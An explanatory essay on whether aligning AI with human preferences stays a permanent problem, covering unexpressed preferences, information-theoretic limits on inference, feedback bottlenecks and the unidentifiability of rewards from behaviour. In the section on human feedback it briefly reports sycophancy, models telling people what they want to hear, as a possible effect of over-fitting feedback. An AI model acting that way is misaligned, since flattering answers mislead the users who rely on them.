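# Is alignment to human preferences a permanent problem that better models cannot dissolve?

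## What does the claim say?

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, define AI alignment as the problem of ensuring that artificial intelligence systems behave in ways humans prefer. Part of the difficulty arises in ordinary use, even when nothing malfunctions. For example, a woman types "recommend a laptop" into a chat assistant. She can spend about $900, carries her computer on a train every day, and cannot bear fan noise in a quiet room, but her message mentions none of this. The assistant recommends a well-reviewed laptop at a reasonable price, and she returns it within a week because of the fan.

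Even an assistant with more information about laptops and better reasoning would have no way to find out about the fan, because she never told anyone. The claim generalises from cases like hers. It holds that people want things they have not communicated, and that no gain in capability would let a system read preferences that were never expressed. If that is right, part of alignment is a permanent problem, because however much models improved, somebody would still have to ask her what she wanted, or she would have to say.

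Requests like hers are common. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, use the same one as their example of a clear goal with key details missing, such as the budget and the intended use. They analysed 5,000 queries that people sent to a commercial AI assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. The models they tested asked a clarifying question in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models showed no clear improvement over smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to ask partly to training that rewards direct answers. Larger models could still get better at guessing what users left out without asking more often, so the result is not clear support for the claim.

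### The terms

A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, whether or not they have ever stated it or acted on it. The laptop buyer ranked a silent machine above a faster one before she had ever shopped for either. A person's stated preference is what they say they want, and their revealed preference is what their choices indicate they want. Both are evidence of the ranking, but either can be misleading.

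Evidence is everything the system has received that bears on a person's preferences: the request, past choices, records, and what it learned about people in training. Training also supplies the prior, which is the probability the system assigns to each possible preference before it learns anything about the particular person. Suppose seven in ten laptop buyers prefer a lighter machine to a larger screen. An assistant that knows only this should recommend the lighter machine, and it will be wrong for three buyers in ten.

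Capability is how well a system draws conclusions and acts on the evidence it has, as distinct from how much evidence it has. The two are easy to confuse because a new model often has better reasoning as well as newer training data, a longer memory and access to the user's files. In *the limiting factor in ai programming is the synchronization*, a programmer describes the work of making a coding model understand what one wants. A reader replied that they had photographed their own room, given the pictures to a model and told it to infer their intentions, and they thought this worked much better than written prompts. That is one user's impression, but any improvement came from the extra evidence, since the photographs did not change the model's capability.

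The gap is the difference between what a person wants and what the evidence available to the system shows about it. Part of the gap comes from inferences that a poor reasoner misses, and better models can make those. The rest is residual uncertainty, the uncertainty about a preference that remains after the best possible use of all the evidence. There is a formal proof that no amount of reasoning can reduce it. Only new evidence can, and the most direct way to get some is elicitation, which means getting a person to communicate a preference by asking, offering choices or showing drafts.

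Missing preferences also differ from missing facts. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes requests that pose their problem clearly but leave out information about the case. It compares them to what clinicians call the inference gap, which is the difference between what a doctor knows at the bedside and what a decision about the patient requires. A doctor can often close that gap by ordering a test, and an assistant can look up whether the buyer's office software runs on a given machine. The claim is about preferences such as her feelings about fans, which are not in any manual.

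### Four things "never expressed" can mean

The phrase "preferences that people never expressed" covers four different situations, and the claim seems obvious or absurd depending on which one the reader has in mind.

An omitted preference is one the user has left out of this request but revealed elsewhere. For example, the buyer told a friend by email last month that $900 was her limit, so an assistant that can search her mail could find it.

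Other preferences do not appear in this person's records but are common among people. She has never said that the battery should last through a working day or that the keyboard should suit the language she writes in. Jan Leike, in *What is the alignment problem?*, calls such preferences implicit intentions. His examples are that a model should not use toxic language, give harmful advice or make things up. Users almost never write these down, and a system with a good prior does not need them to.

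A private preference is peculiar to one person and has left no trace. A buyer's dislike of fan noise is private if she has never complained about a fan in writing and never bought anything because it was quiet. Neither her records nor knowledge of buyers in general would point to it. Private preferences can be hard to report even for the person who has them. In the post on synchronization, a programmer who produces bioinformatics software with AI help every day says that most of these preferences do not exist as language and that some become noticeable only when the code violates them.

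Lastly, a preference may be unformed. The buyer may have no view yet on whether a larger screen is worth an extra half kilogram, and may form one only when she holds both machines. Until she does, there is no fact about her preference to find, whereas with the fan the fact exists but the evidence fails to reveal it. Kanwal and Tran argue that people construct many of their preferences through interaction, including with AI systems, and they object to treating preferences as fixed targets that a system only has to infer.

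*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division in research on interface design. It reviews 198 interactive AI systems and sorts them partly by what each design assumes about the details a user leaves open. A detail is underexpressed if the user has a specific answer in mind but has not conveyed it. Omitted, common and private preferences all fall into this category, because they differ in how much the system could know, not in the user's state of mind. A detail is indeterminate if the user has not settled it but would accept some alternatives and reject others on seeing them. This matches the unformed case. A detail is underconstrained if any reasonable choice will do, such as the colour of the box when the buyer does not care. Counting everything a request fails to specify would therefore overstate the gap, because the count would include details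 about which the user has no preference.

These distinctions affect which preferences a benchmark can measure. Zhang and colleagues built VagueBench by taking complete requests from real users and deleting parts of them. For example, a request for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications becomes a request for help with the article. A simulated user has the full request and reveals a missing detail when the model asks the right question. Because a person had already put every missing detail into words, the design works well for omitted details but cannot test preferences that are unformed or that their owner cannot articulate.

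### A weak claim and a strong claim

The weak claim is that some preferences cannot be inferred by any model, however capable, so some direct communication will always be needed. A single private preference that matters is enough to make this claim true, even if models can infer nearly all the others without being told.

The strong claim is that gains in capability do not narrow the gap at all, and that only direct communication does. A single preference that a better model infers and a worse one misses, from the same evidence, would refute it. Some evidence already counts against the literal claim. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports an experiment with 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, in which researchers included some requirements in the prompt, omitted others and checked the outputs for both. Models often satisfied the omitted requirements, so they can meet unstated wishes,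 at least where these are predictable enough for researchers to list. But the models guessed inconsistently, and their performance on unstated requirements was more likely to degrade after a model update than their performance on stated ones. This counts against the assumption that each new version will guess better than the last. The experiment dates from early 2025, and current models may behave differently.

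A defender could say that the strong claim was always only about private and unformed preferences. This narrower claim is much harder to refute, but it differs little from the weak claim.

Both versions of the claim concern unexpressed preferences, so they would still apply if people's wants never changed. A separate argument for permanence does depend on change. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to parenting, marriage and diplomacy, where nobody reaches a permanent solution because the parties keep changing and have to keep renegotiating. On this argument, even if everyone told their AI systems everything they wanted today, some of it would be out of date next year.

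### Kaleta's argument

Kaleta argues for the claim from how prompts fail. A prompt, the written request a person gives a model, can fail through a lack of cognition, context or alignment. In the laptop case, a model that lacks cognition might misjudge whether a processor can handle video editing, and one that lacks context might not know which machines are on sale this month. A model with both the reasoning and the facts can still recommend something the buyer does not want, and this remaining failure is a lack of alignment.

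Kaleta argues that cognition and context improve as models improve, but that alignment remains a problem after these other causes of failure have gone, because it depends on communication between the person and the model. He ties the difficulty to the ratio of the task's scope to the prompt's length. A ten-word prompt for a sorting function leaves little open, while a ten-word prompt for an online shop leaves the model to make hundreds of decisions, and the shop's owner may have views on many of them.

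The ratio is a helpful but rough measure. It doesn't account for what the system already knows, and a short prompt can be enough between parties who share a history. A small task can also need a long prompt. One reader of the post on synchronization reports sometimes writing five paragraphs to describe a relatively small change to a program, because the change was subtle. Adding words can also hurt performance. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that models did worse when every requirement was put into a single prompt, because they struggled with long and complex instructions. This last problem is a limit of capability, and better models may well remove it.

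Kaleta allows one exception, direct thought-based communication, which would remove the bottleneck by letting a person pass a thought to the machine without first turning it into words. The programmer with the bioinformatics software is likewise sure that a model holding the entire state of the author's mind could do the author's coding work. The exception implies that the problem lies in communication between person and machine, not in anything peculiar to AI. Passing thoughts directly would help with private preferences, including those that are hard to put into words, but not with a choice the buyer has yet to think about, such as screen size.

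The argument is weakest where it separates context from alignment. The $900 limit in the buyer's email is information about what she wants, so a recommendation that ignores it looks like a failure of alignment. But the remedy is to fetch the email, which is how a model gains context, and Kaleta grants that context improves. Common preferences raise a similar doubt, since the buyer gets a battery that lasts all day without communicating anything. For private preferences, Kaleta can safely infer that the problem will remain because it depends on communication. For omitted and common preferences, the inference also requires that better models will not get better at finding and guessing them, and Kaleta's three causes of failure do not show this.

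### Which sense of "alignment"?

The claim uses "alignment" to mean a match between the result and what the person wanted. By this definition, the noisy laptop that the buyer returned is a failure of alignment, whatever the assistant knew and however hard it tried. Matching results to wishes is an old ambition in computing. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* opens with DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", a command on the Symbolics Lisp Machine. When a user typed it after an error, the machine tried to work out the intended instruction, with surprising success.

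Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined alignment in 2018 by the assistant's motives: an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes apples is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. Learning more about the employer would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. By this definition, the laptop recommendation may be an honest mistake, and the gap, even if permanent, is not a permanent alignment problem. The definition also requires the assistant to try to clarify the person's wishes when they would want it to, which means weighing how much the decision matters to them, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying a question would be. An assistant that failed to ask about the fan because it didn't care about the answer would not be aligned.

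The answer changes again under Leike's definition. He calls a system capable if it could do what the human wanted, and aligned if it does that as well as it could. An assistant with no evidence about the fan could have done what the buyer wanted only by luck, so its failure would count as a lack of capability. The claim depends on a narrower sense of "capability" that excludes how much evidence the system has. Two people could therefore agree about everything that happened to the buyer, while one calls the claim false using Leike's definition and the other calls it true using the narrower one.

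John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, does not count a failure as an alignment failure if a system with better general predictive power would fix it. This test excludes the email and the battery, since a better predictor would get both right. It does not exclude the fan, because a better predictor with the same evidence would still miss it. But that does not make the fan an alignment failure, because Wentworth says only what to exclude. He thinks the hard part is getting a system to aim at human values, which may already be somewhere in its model of the world. Whether a system that knows what people want will also act on it is a separate dispute. Under Wentworth's test, the strong claim that better prediction fixes no alignment failure is true by definition, so it gives no information about how much of what people leave unsaid a better model could work out.

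## Why can a better model not make up for missing information?

The strongest argument for the claim starts with two people who want different things but give a model the same evidence. Suppose two diners each send a booking assistant the message "table for two on Friday at eight". One wants a quiet table and the other a lively one, but neither says so, and the assistant knows nothing else about them. Its input is the same in both cases, so it responds in the same way. Whether it books a quiet table or a lively one, it fails one of the diners.

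Choosing at random would not help, because both diners would have the same chance of getting a quiet table, and changing that chance to help one would make things worse for the other. Reasoning for longer would not help either, because the model would still be working from the same message and could not tell the two diners apart. Only a response that suits both diners would work, such as a list with one table of each kind. But the diner would then supply the missing information by picking a table, which is a form of elicitation.

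### The best possible guess

A system that cannot tell diners apart can still do well on average by relying on how common each preference is. Suppose 70% of diners want a quiet table and 30% want a lively one. Always booking a quiet table would be right 70% of the time, while booking quiet tables for a random 70% of diners would be right only 58% of the time. A model that wrongly estimated that most diners want a lively table, and always booked one, would be right only 30% of the time. A better model can therefore raise accuracy to 70%, but no model can exceed that from the request alone.

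Information theory measures the uncertainty behind this ceiling in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If X is the diner's preference and p(x) is the share of diners with preference x, the uncertainty about X, called its entropy, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For the diners this comes to 0.88 bits, a little less than the 1 bit in a fair coin toss, because odds of 70 to 30 make the answer slightly predictable.

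Now suppose the assistant can also see each diner's past bookings, which indicate the right kind of table 90% of the time, whichever kind the diner prefers. The best policy is to follow the bookings, because even when they indicate a lively table, the less common preference, they are right 79% of the time. The ceiling on accuracy rises to 90%, and the average remaining uncertainty falls to about 0.43 bits. This is the residual uncertainty, H(X|E), the entropy of the preference X given the evidence E.

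A weak model might ignore the bookings and stay at 70%, while a perfect one would reach 90%. To get past 90%, even the perfect model would need new evidence, such as an answer from the diner. The example therefore supports a limit on inference, but it also counts against the strong claim, because the perfect model does 20 percentage points better than the weak one with the same evidence and no new input from the diner.

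### The general form

Two real diners rarely leave exactly the same evidence. One writes "please", and the other books from a different phone. The argument still works if these differences have nothing to do with noise, and a theorem called the data-processing inequality makes this precise. It applies whenever information flows in one direction, from the preference X to the evidence E and from the evidence to the system's output A:

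I(X; A) ≤ I(X; E)

Here I(X; E), the mutual information between the preference and the evidence, is the number of bits by which the evidence reduces uncertainty about the preference, or H(X) − H(X|E). For the past bookings, it is a little under half a bit. I(X; A) is the same quantity for the output. The inequality means that the output cannot contain more information about the preference than the evidence did, whatever computation produced it. The only condition is that E must include all the information the system has about the preference.

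Fano's inequality turns the remaining uncertainty into a minimum rate of error:

h(p) + p log₂(K − 1) ≥ H(X|E)

In this formula, p is the probability that the system's guess is wrong, K is the number of preferences the person might have, and h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the guess is wrong. *Quantum information theory* proves the formula by showing that anyone who knows the guess can recover the true preference by answering at most two questions. The first is whether the guess was wrong, which takes h(p) bits on average to answer. If it was wrong, the second is which of the other K − 1 preferences is the true one, which takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. When the system is rarely wrong, h(p) is small and the second question rarely comes up, so few bits are needed on average. If the residual uncertainty is large, the system must therefore be wrong often.

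With only two kinds of table, K − 1 is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so only h(p) remains. The results for the diners are:

| Evidence | Residual uncertainty | Lowest error rate Fano's inequality allows | Lowest error rate any system can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 0.88 bits | 30% | 30% |
| The request and past bookings | 0.43 bits | about 9% | 10% |
| The diner's own truthful answer | 0 bits | 0% | 0% |

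Many papers on alignment use a simpler version, which *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives for K equally likely options. In this version, the error rate is at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ K, where I is the information the system's guess contains about the true option. Since log₂ K is the initial uncertainty, a system needs nearly that many bits to be right most of the time. This version is also weaker. With two options the bound is never above zero, so it sets no limit for the diners.

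### Human feedback as a narrow channel

People give AI systems information about what they want, for instance by rating a model's answers during training. In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) treats this feedback as a channel of limited capacity and asks how well any system could do with the information that gets through.

In Cao's model, information about what a person truly wants passes through two stages, each of which can lose some of it. The person first forms an internal judgement, such as a feeling that one answer is better than another, and then expresses that judgement as feedback the system can observe, such as a rating. Cognitive capacity is the most information about the person's wants that the judgement can hold, and articulation capacity is the most information about the judgement that the feedback can hold. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback can carry no more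 information about the person's wants than the smaller of these two capacities. Cao expects the judgement stage to be the usual bottleneck, citing cognitive science research on how people simplify the decisions they face.

Cao then uses the simpler version of Fano's inequality to prove a lower bound on the system's average loss, measured on a scale from 0 to 1:

average loss ≥ L × (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ K)

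K is the number of different things the person might want, C is the capacity of the feedback in bits, and L is the least the system can lose by acting on the wrong one. If the right-hand side is negative, the floor is zero.

For example, suppose a diner has ten independent yes-or-no preferences about a table, each equally likely to go either way, and the booking fails unless all ten are right. Then K is 1,024, log₂ K is 10 and L is 1. If her feedback can carry at most four bits, the system fails at least half the time. Reducing failures to 10% would require at least eight bits. The true minimum failure rate can be much higher than the bound. If her feedback consists of four yes-or-no answers, no system can get all ten preferences right more than once in 64 attempts on average.

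The proof assumes that all K possibilities are equally likely and that the context gives no information about which one is true. This excludes the 70:30 odds and the past bookings, which a capable model would use. The proof also assumes that each action suits at most one of the K possibilities, which Cao notes must be checked for each task. The theorem therefore describes a constructed set of hard cases and does not estimate how often systems fail real users. Cao leaves measuring real feedback capacity to future work.

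Cao emphasises that adding more labels cannot remove the floor, because every example in the model has its own target and the system acts on one piece of feedback about that target. Ratings from a thousand other diners do not reveal what this one wants. The result still allows a system to learn more about the same person over time. If the diner's ten preferences stay the same from week to week, she can answer the other six questions next Friday, which in Cao's terms would increase C.

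Cao also suggests that once a system has extracted everything useful from the feedback, more optimisation can do harm because the system starts to fit the feedback's quirks. This could help to explain sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. The explanation is consistent with the theory, but it needs separate evidence. If it is right, a model that fits its feedback better would sometimes give users worse answers.

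### The cost of reaching agreement

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks how long people and capable AI systems need to communicate with each other before they agree. The peer-reviewed version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), gives several lower bounds on that length.

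The model has N parties, including humans and AI systems, and M objectives, each of which assigns every state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The parties exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree when, for every objective, the scores that any two of them expect differ by no more than a tolerance ε, with high probability. Nayebi assumes ideal conditions for the main bound: the parties are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message without noise. Even so, there are cases in which any method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to

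M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this quantity, and doubling the number of parties quadruples it. The tolerance matters much less, since halving it adds only a fixed number of bits for each objective.

To prove this, Nayebi constructs a case where each party privately holds a random number and the score depends on the sum. No party can work out another's number by thinking, so somebody has to send it. The private numbers play the same role as the laptop buyer's dislike of fan noise, and the theorem gives a minimum for how much the parties must communicate.

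This supports the part of the claim about computing power. Nayebi concludes that no amount of computational power or rationality can avoid the overhead once there are enough objectives or parties, and that trying to encode "all human values" is therefore intractable. He advises choosing a small set of objectives that people can agree on. How far his conclusion applies depends on M, the number of objectives. An overhead proportional to M is manageable if human values come down to a few hundred objectives, but prohibitive if each of an enormous number of situations has its own objective.

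The bounds show that hard cases exist, but not that ordinary requests are among them. The diner, for example, needs only a single bit to tell the assistant which table she wants. Nayebi also proves that the parties reach agreement after a finite number of messages, so the theorem shows that alignment requires communication, not that it is impossible. Agreement is also symmetrical, so the parties would satisfy the definition if the diner adopted the assistant's view of where she should sit, which is not what most people mean by aligning a system with her preferences.

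A better reasoner could save a great deal of effort, though it could not go below the unavoidable minimum. In the same work, Nayebi also considers parties with limited computing power, who learn about each other by sampling one another's responses. In the worst case, where they disagree only about something very rare, the time they need grows exponentially with the number of possible states of the world. For parties with unlimited computing power, the number of messages needed grows only in proportion to the number of states.

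### How high is the floor?

Even if a proof shows that some error will always remain, that error may be too small to notice. In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) prove that when a family of tasks contains more information than prompts can carry, the model cannot tell some of the tasks apart, and some error remains regardless of data or scaling. Their example is a patient whose pain can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 but who reports it on a ten-point scale. Each point covers a tenth of the range, and the model has to treat everyone who reports the same number alike.

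The model's best estimate is the middle of the interval. If all levels of pain are equally likely, its typical error is about 0.03, or 3% of the full range. No increase in model size would remove this error, but it would matter only for decisions that depended on very fine differences in pain. A hundred-point scale would cut the error to about 0.003 if the patient could report pain that precisely.

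The lowest error rate a system can reach depends on how much people differ and how much their evidence reveals. If 99% of diners wanted a quiet table, a system could be right 99% of the time from the request alone, though the identical-evidence argument would still be valid. Whether the system should ask a question also depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. The wrong table makes a diner's evening worse, but the wrong medical treatment could do lasting harm, so the same error rate can justify asking the patient but not the diner.

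Nobody knows how accurately the best possible model could guess a real user's preferences from the available evidence. The diner example stipulates how preferences relate to past bookings, but for an actual person that relationship is unknown. Details that look irrelevant may also be informative. Perhaps diners who book for half past six want quiet more often than those who book for nine. A better model might find such a pattern and guess right more often without any new evidence. The data-processing inequality allows this, because the information was already in the evidence. When today's models guess wrong, we can't tell from the inequality alone whether a better model could do better with the same evidence.

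### What if the system collects more evidence?

The most serious objection is that these proofs hold the evidence fixed, while a capable system can gather more. The assistant could search the diner's email, remember how she reacted to earlier bookings, or use her phone's microphone to learn how long she stays in noisy rooms. In principle, it might even use recordings of her brain activity. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because each new source adds to E, but it lowers the floor without the diner having to answer a question.

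Mguni and colleagues accept part of this objection. They suggest that external memory and inputs other than text, such as images, may reduce the limits they describe. They add that a model has to compress everything it receives into an internal representation of finite size, which can make different cases look alike again. That limit depends on features of the model, such as how much text it can take in at once. Larger models could relax it, so it doesn't support the strong claim.

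Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, separate the uncertainty that more evidence can remove from the uncertainty that it cannot. They study how well any system could recover a speaker's intended meaning from the words alone, and they prove a ceiling that applies even to a perfect learner trained on unlimited text. They also divide the uncertainty that the words leave into two parts:

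H(M|U) = H(M|U, C) + I(M; C|U)

M is the meaning, U is the utterance, and C is the context, including who is speaking and what they said before. H(M|U, C) is the ambiguity that remains once a listener has both the words and the context, and I(M; C|U) is the information about the meaning that the context adds to the words. Cheng and Cotterell support the theory with experiments on artificial languages, Mandarin sentences with omitted pronouns, and descriptions of colours.

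They assume that context generally leaves little ambiguity, because people usually understand each other. If preferences worked the same way, a system with enough context could recover most of what people leave unsaid. But speakers choose their words so that a listener who shares the context will understand what they mean, and they may not mean to convey all their preferences. A diner who asks for a table may not be trying to convey anything about noise, so the context need not reveal whether she prefers a quiet one. An assistant that understood her request perfectly could still be unsure where to seat her.

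Whether the extra evidence refutes the claim depends on what "never expressed" means. If the diner mentioned a limit on noise in an email, she expressed the preference, so finding the email does not refute the claim. A record of her leaving loud restaurants early is harder to classify, because she has not told anyone what she wants but her behaviour is some evidence of it. If "expressed" means "deliberately communicated", the system has inferred a preference she never expressed, and the claim is false in this case. If it means "left any evidence at all", the claim holds, but it means only that a system cannot learn a preference from no evidence, which hardly anyone would dispute.

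Brain recordings show the difference most clearly, because they might reveal a preference that she had neither stated nor acted on. Kaleta's exception for direct thought-based communication covers a person who chooses to pass on a thought, but a recording could reveal one that she did not mean to share. Even so, in Cao's model, a perfect reading of someone's judgement would recover only the information lost between their judgement and their feedback, not the information lost between what they want and their judgement. If the second loss is larger, as Cao expects, reading the judgement would not raise the limit on what the system can learn.

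The objection also makes it harder to separate capability from evidence. A system that knows where to look for evidence, and can get permission to look there, is more capable in the ordinary sense than one that waits for a better prompt. Holding the evidence fixed is a fair way to isolate the limit set by missing information, but it does not predict how much a more capable assistant will know about its user, because the assistant's actions partly determine what evidence it has.

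The weak claim therefore needs a premise that neither inequality supplies: for some preferences, the only way to get the evidence is for the person to communicate it. This is plausible for a taste that has never affected anything the person said or did, at least while no instrument can read it directly. But the premise is empirical, and better sensors or longer records could make it false for preferences that are private today.

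## Can preferences be read from behaviour alone?

Suppose the assistant has those longer records, covering every restaurant a diner has ever booked, and can predict without error which table she would take on any evening in any city. Nobody could learn anything more by watching her. The assistant would still have to work out which of her choices got her what she wanted and which were mistakes, and it could not do so from the choices alone.

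### From behaviour back to reward

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives a system a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the system learns the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) suggested using it to learn skills from an expert or to find out what a natural system is optimising. When the behaviour is a person's, the reward function represents her preferences because it ranks outcomes.

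In the standard setting, a person moves between states, such as being at home or in a quiet restaurant, by taking actions. Her policy specifies what she does in each state. She tries to maximise her total reward over time, but a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as one now, where γ is a number below 1. The observer knows her policy and where each action leads, and has to infer her reward from these.

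The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a person does. If every table gave a diner the same reward, for example, any booking she made would be optimal. Ng and Russell call the general problem degeneracy, meaning that the observed policy is optimal under each of a large set of rewards.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem, which describes the whole set when rewards depend only on the state. A reward R fits the policy π exactly when

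(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R lists the reward for each state. P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states when the person follows her policy, and P_a contains the probabilities when she takes action a instead. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward she can expect from each state if she follows her policy. The condition therefore requires that switching to another action for one step never increases her expected total reward. An R of all zeros satisfies it, and so does any solution multiplied by a positive number.

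Ng and Russell choose among the solutions by preferring the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the algorithm's designer, not from the behaviour.

Another family of rewards that fit equally well comes from reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Take any function Φ that gives each state a score, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

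R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Replacing R with R′ is like giving the diner a voucher when she enters each place and taking back one of equal present value when she leaves. Over a whole evening the vouchers cancel, except for the score of the place where she started. The value of every plan from that starting point changes by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. An observer cannot tell R from R′ by watching her act optimally, but an assistant that maximised R′ for her would do just as well as one that maximised R.

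### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Real people, unlike the person considered so far, do not act optimally. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumed she acted optimally would conclude that she wanted to miss it. More likely, she wanted to finish earlier than she did and underestimated the work. But the delay would also fit a student who wanted to finish even later and overestimated the work.

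Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this difficulty into a theorem. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p. The planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it includes all her skill, habits and biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The theorem is:

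For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

Let p be a planner that returns the person's policy π for every reward R. Then p(R) = π whatever R is, so every reward is compatible with everything the person does.

The planner in the proof is artificial, but a small example shows the problem with more familiar ones. Suppose the diner can book either a quiet table or a lively one, and always books the quiet one. Three explanations fit:

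| Planner | Reward for a quiet table | Reward for a lively table | What she books | What would be best for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Quiet | Quiet |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Quiet | Lively |
| Fixed habit: books quiet whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Quiet | Either |

All three explanations perfectly predict her past and future bookings, but what an assistant should do for her depends on which one is true. The anti-rational explanation sounds absurd because we believe that people generally pursue what they want, but her bookings don't establish that belief. Habit is harder to dismiss, because many people keep booking the same table long after they have stopped caring which one they get.

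Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a system could do if it acted without knowing the reward. For any policy the system follows, some reward makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, and the diner's true reward is 1 for one table and −1 for the other. Booking the wrong table then gives a loss of 2, the largest possible. An assistant that tosses a coin has an average loss of 1, exactly half, whichever table she prefers. Without some assumption about her planner, an assistant could not guarantee a smaller average loss even if it had watched her all her life.

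### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When many theories fit the same data, as often happens, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this rule, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any planner and reward that fit the diner's behaviour also contain a description of it, because running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The fixed habit is close to this minimum because it consists of only the behaviour and a reward of zero. The explanation that everything she does is what she wants is also close, since it needs only a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the highest reward. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward adds a few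 symbols at most, so we cannot use simplicity to choose between an explanation and its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language that can express these basic operations briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than these. An acceptable explanation has to separate a person's preferences from her mistakes, which takes a great deal of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that an acceptable explanation contains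 information that the behaviour does not.

The remedy fails even if the conjecture is wrong. The acceptable explanation would then be about as simple as both the fixed habit and its own opposite, so simplicity would give the assistant no reason to prefer it.

### What has to come from outside

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that it cannot deduce from observation. One example is that people usually act reasonably given their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann relate this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be (here, the reward) from what is (the behaviour) without an extra premise.

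Collecting more data about behaviour does not remove the need for assumptions. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, list several biases in such data that do not shrink as the sample grows, such as those from unrepresentative samples and unrecorded influences. They argue that avoiding assumptions about where the data came from amounts to making the strongest assumption, that the sample is sufficient for the purpose. They prefer to align systems with explicit principles, partly because they think people are better at stating principles of rational choice than at following them. Those principles would also be normative assumptions, but others could dispute them because they would be written down.

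Paul Christiano had made a closely related argument, without the formal proof, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version because the observer lacks neither data nor computing power, and he considers it wide open.

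Christiano's main reason is that predicting what people do and inferring what they want have different standards of success. A perfectly accurate model of an expert lets a system do exactly what the expert would do, errors included. To do better, the system needs a model of the expert's mistakes to determine which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but accurate predictions do not show which actions were mistakes. Christiano expects describing human imperfections to be about as hard as describing human behaviour in full.

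He allows an exception for narrow tasks. When someone drives from one place to another, the goal is fairly clear and a simple model of the driver's errors is roughly right. He doubts that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Learning the biases from data

If a designer cannot list everyone's biases in advance, a system might learn them. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people in small grid worlds, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged risks. Half also acted somewhat randomly. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how the simulated people planned, then used it to infer the rewards. They measured how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards.

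They knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that they could not learn the planner and the reward together without further assumptions. They assumed that each person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but this still leaves the anti-rational explanation open. One version of their method therefore also started the network as a rational planner and let the data adjust it. Another version learned the planner from tasks where the rewards were already known.

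| What the method assumed | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over all simulated people |
|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 67% |
| The person chooses better actions more often, with random noise | 80% |
| The person is roughly rational, with biases to be learned | 86% |
| The rewards are known for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 90% |
| Neither rough rationality nor known rewards | 3% |

The method without either assumption did almost no better than collecting nothing, so it had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. Yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. For the simulated person who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of actions in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from a rational planner. This is what one would expect from Christiano's argument.

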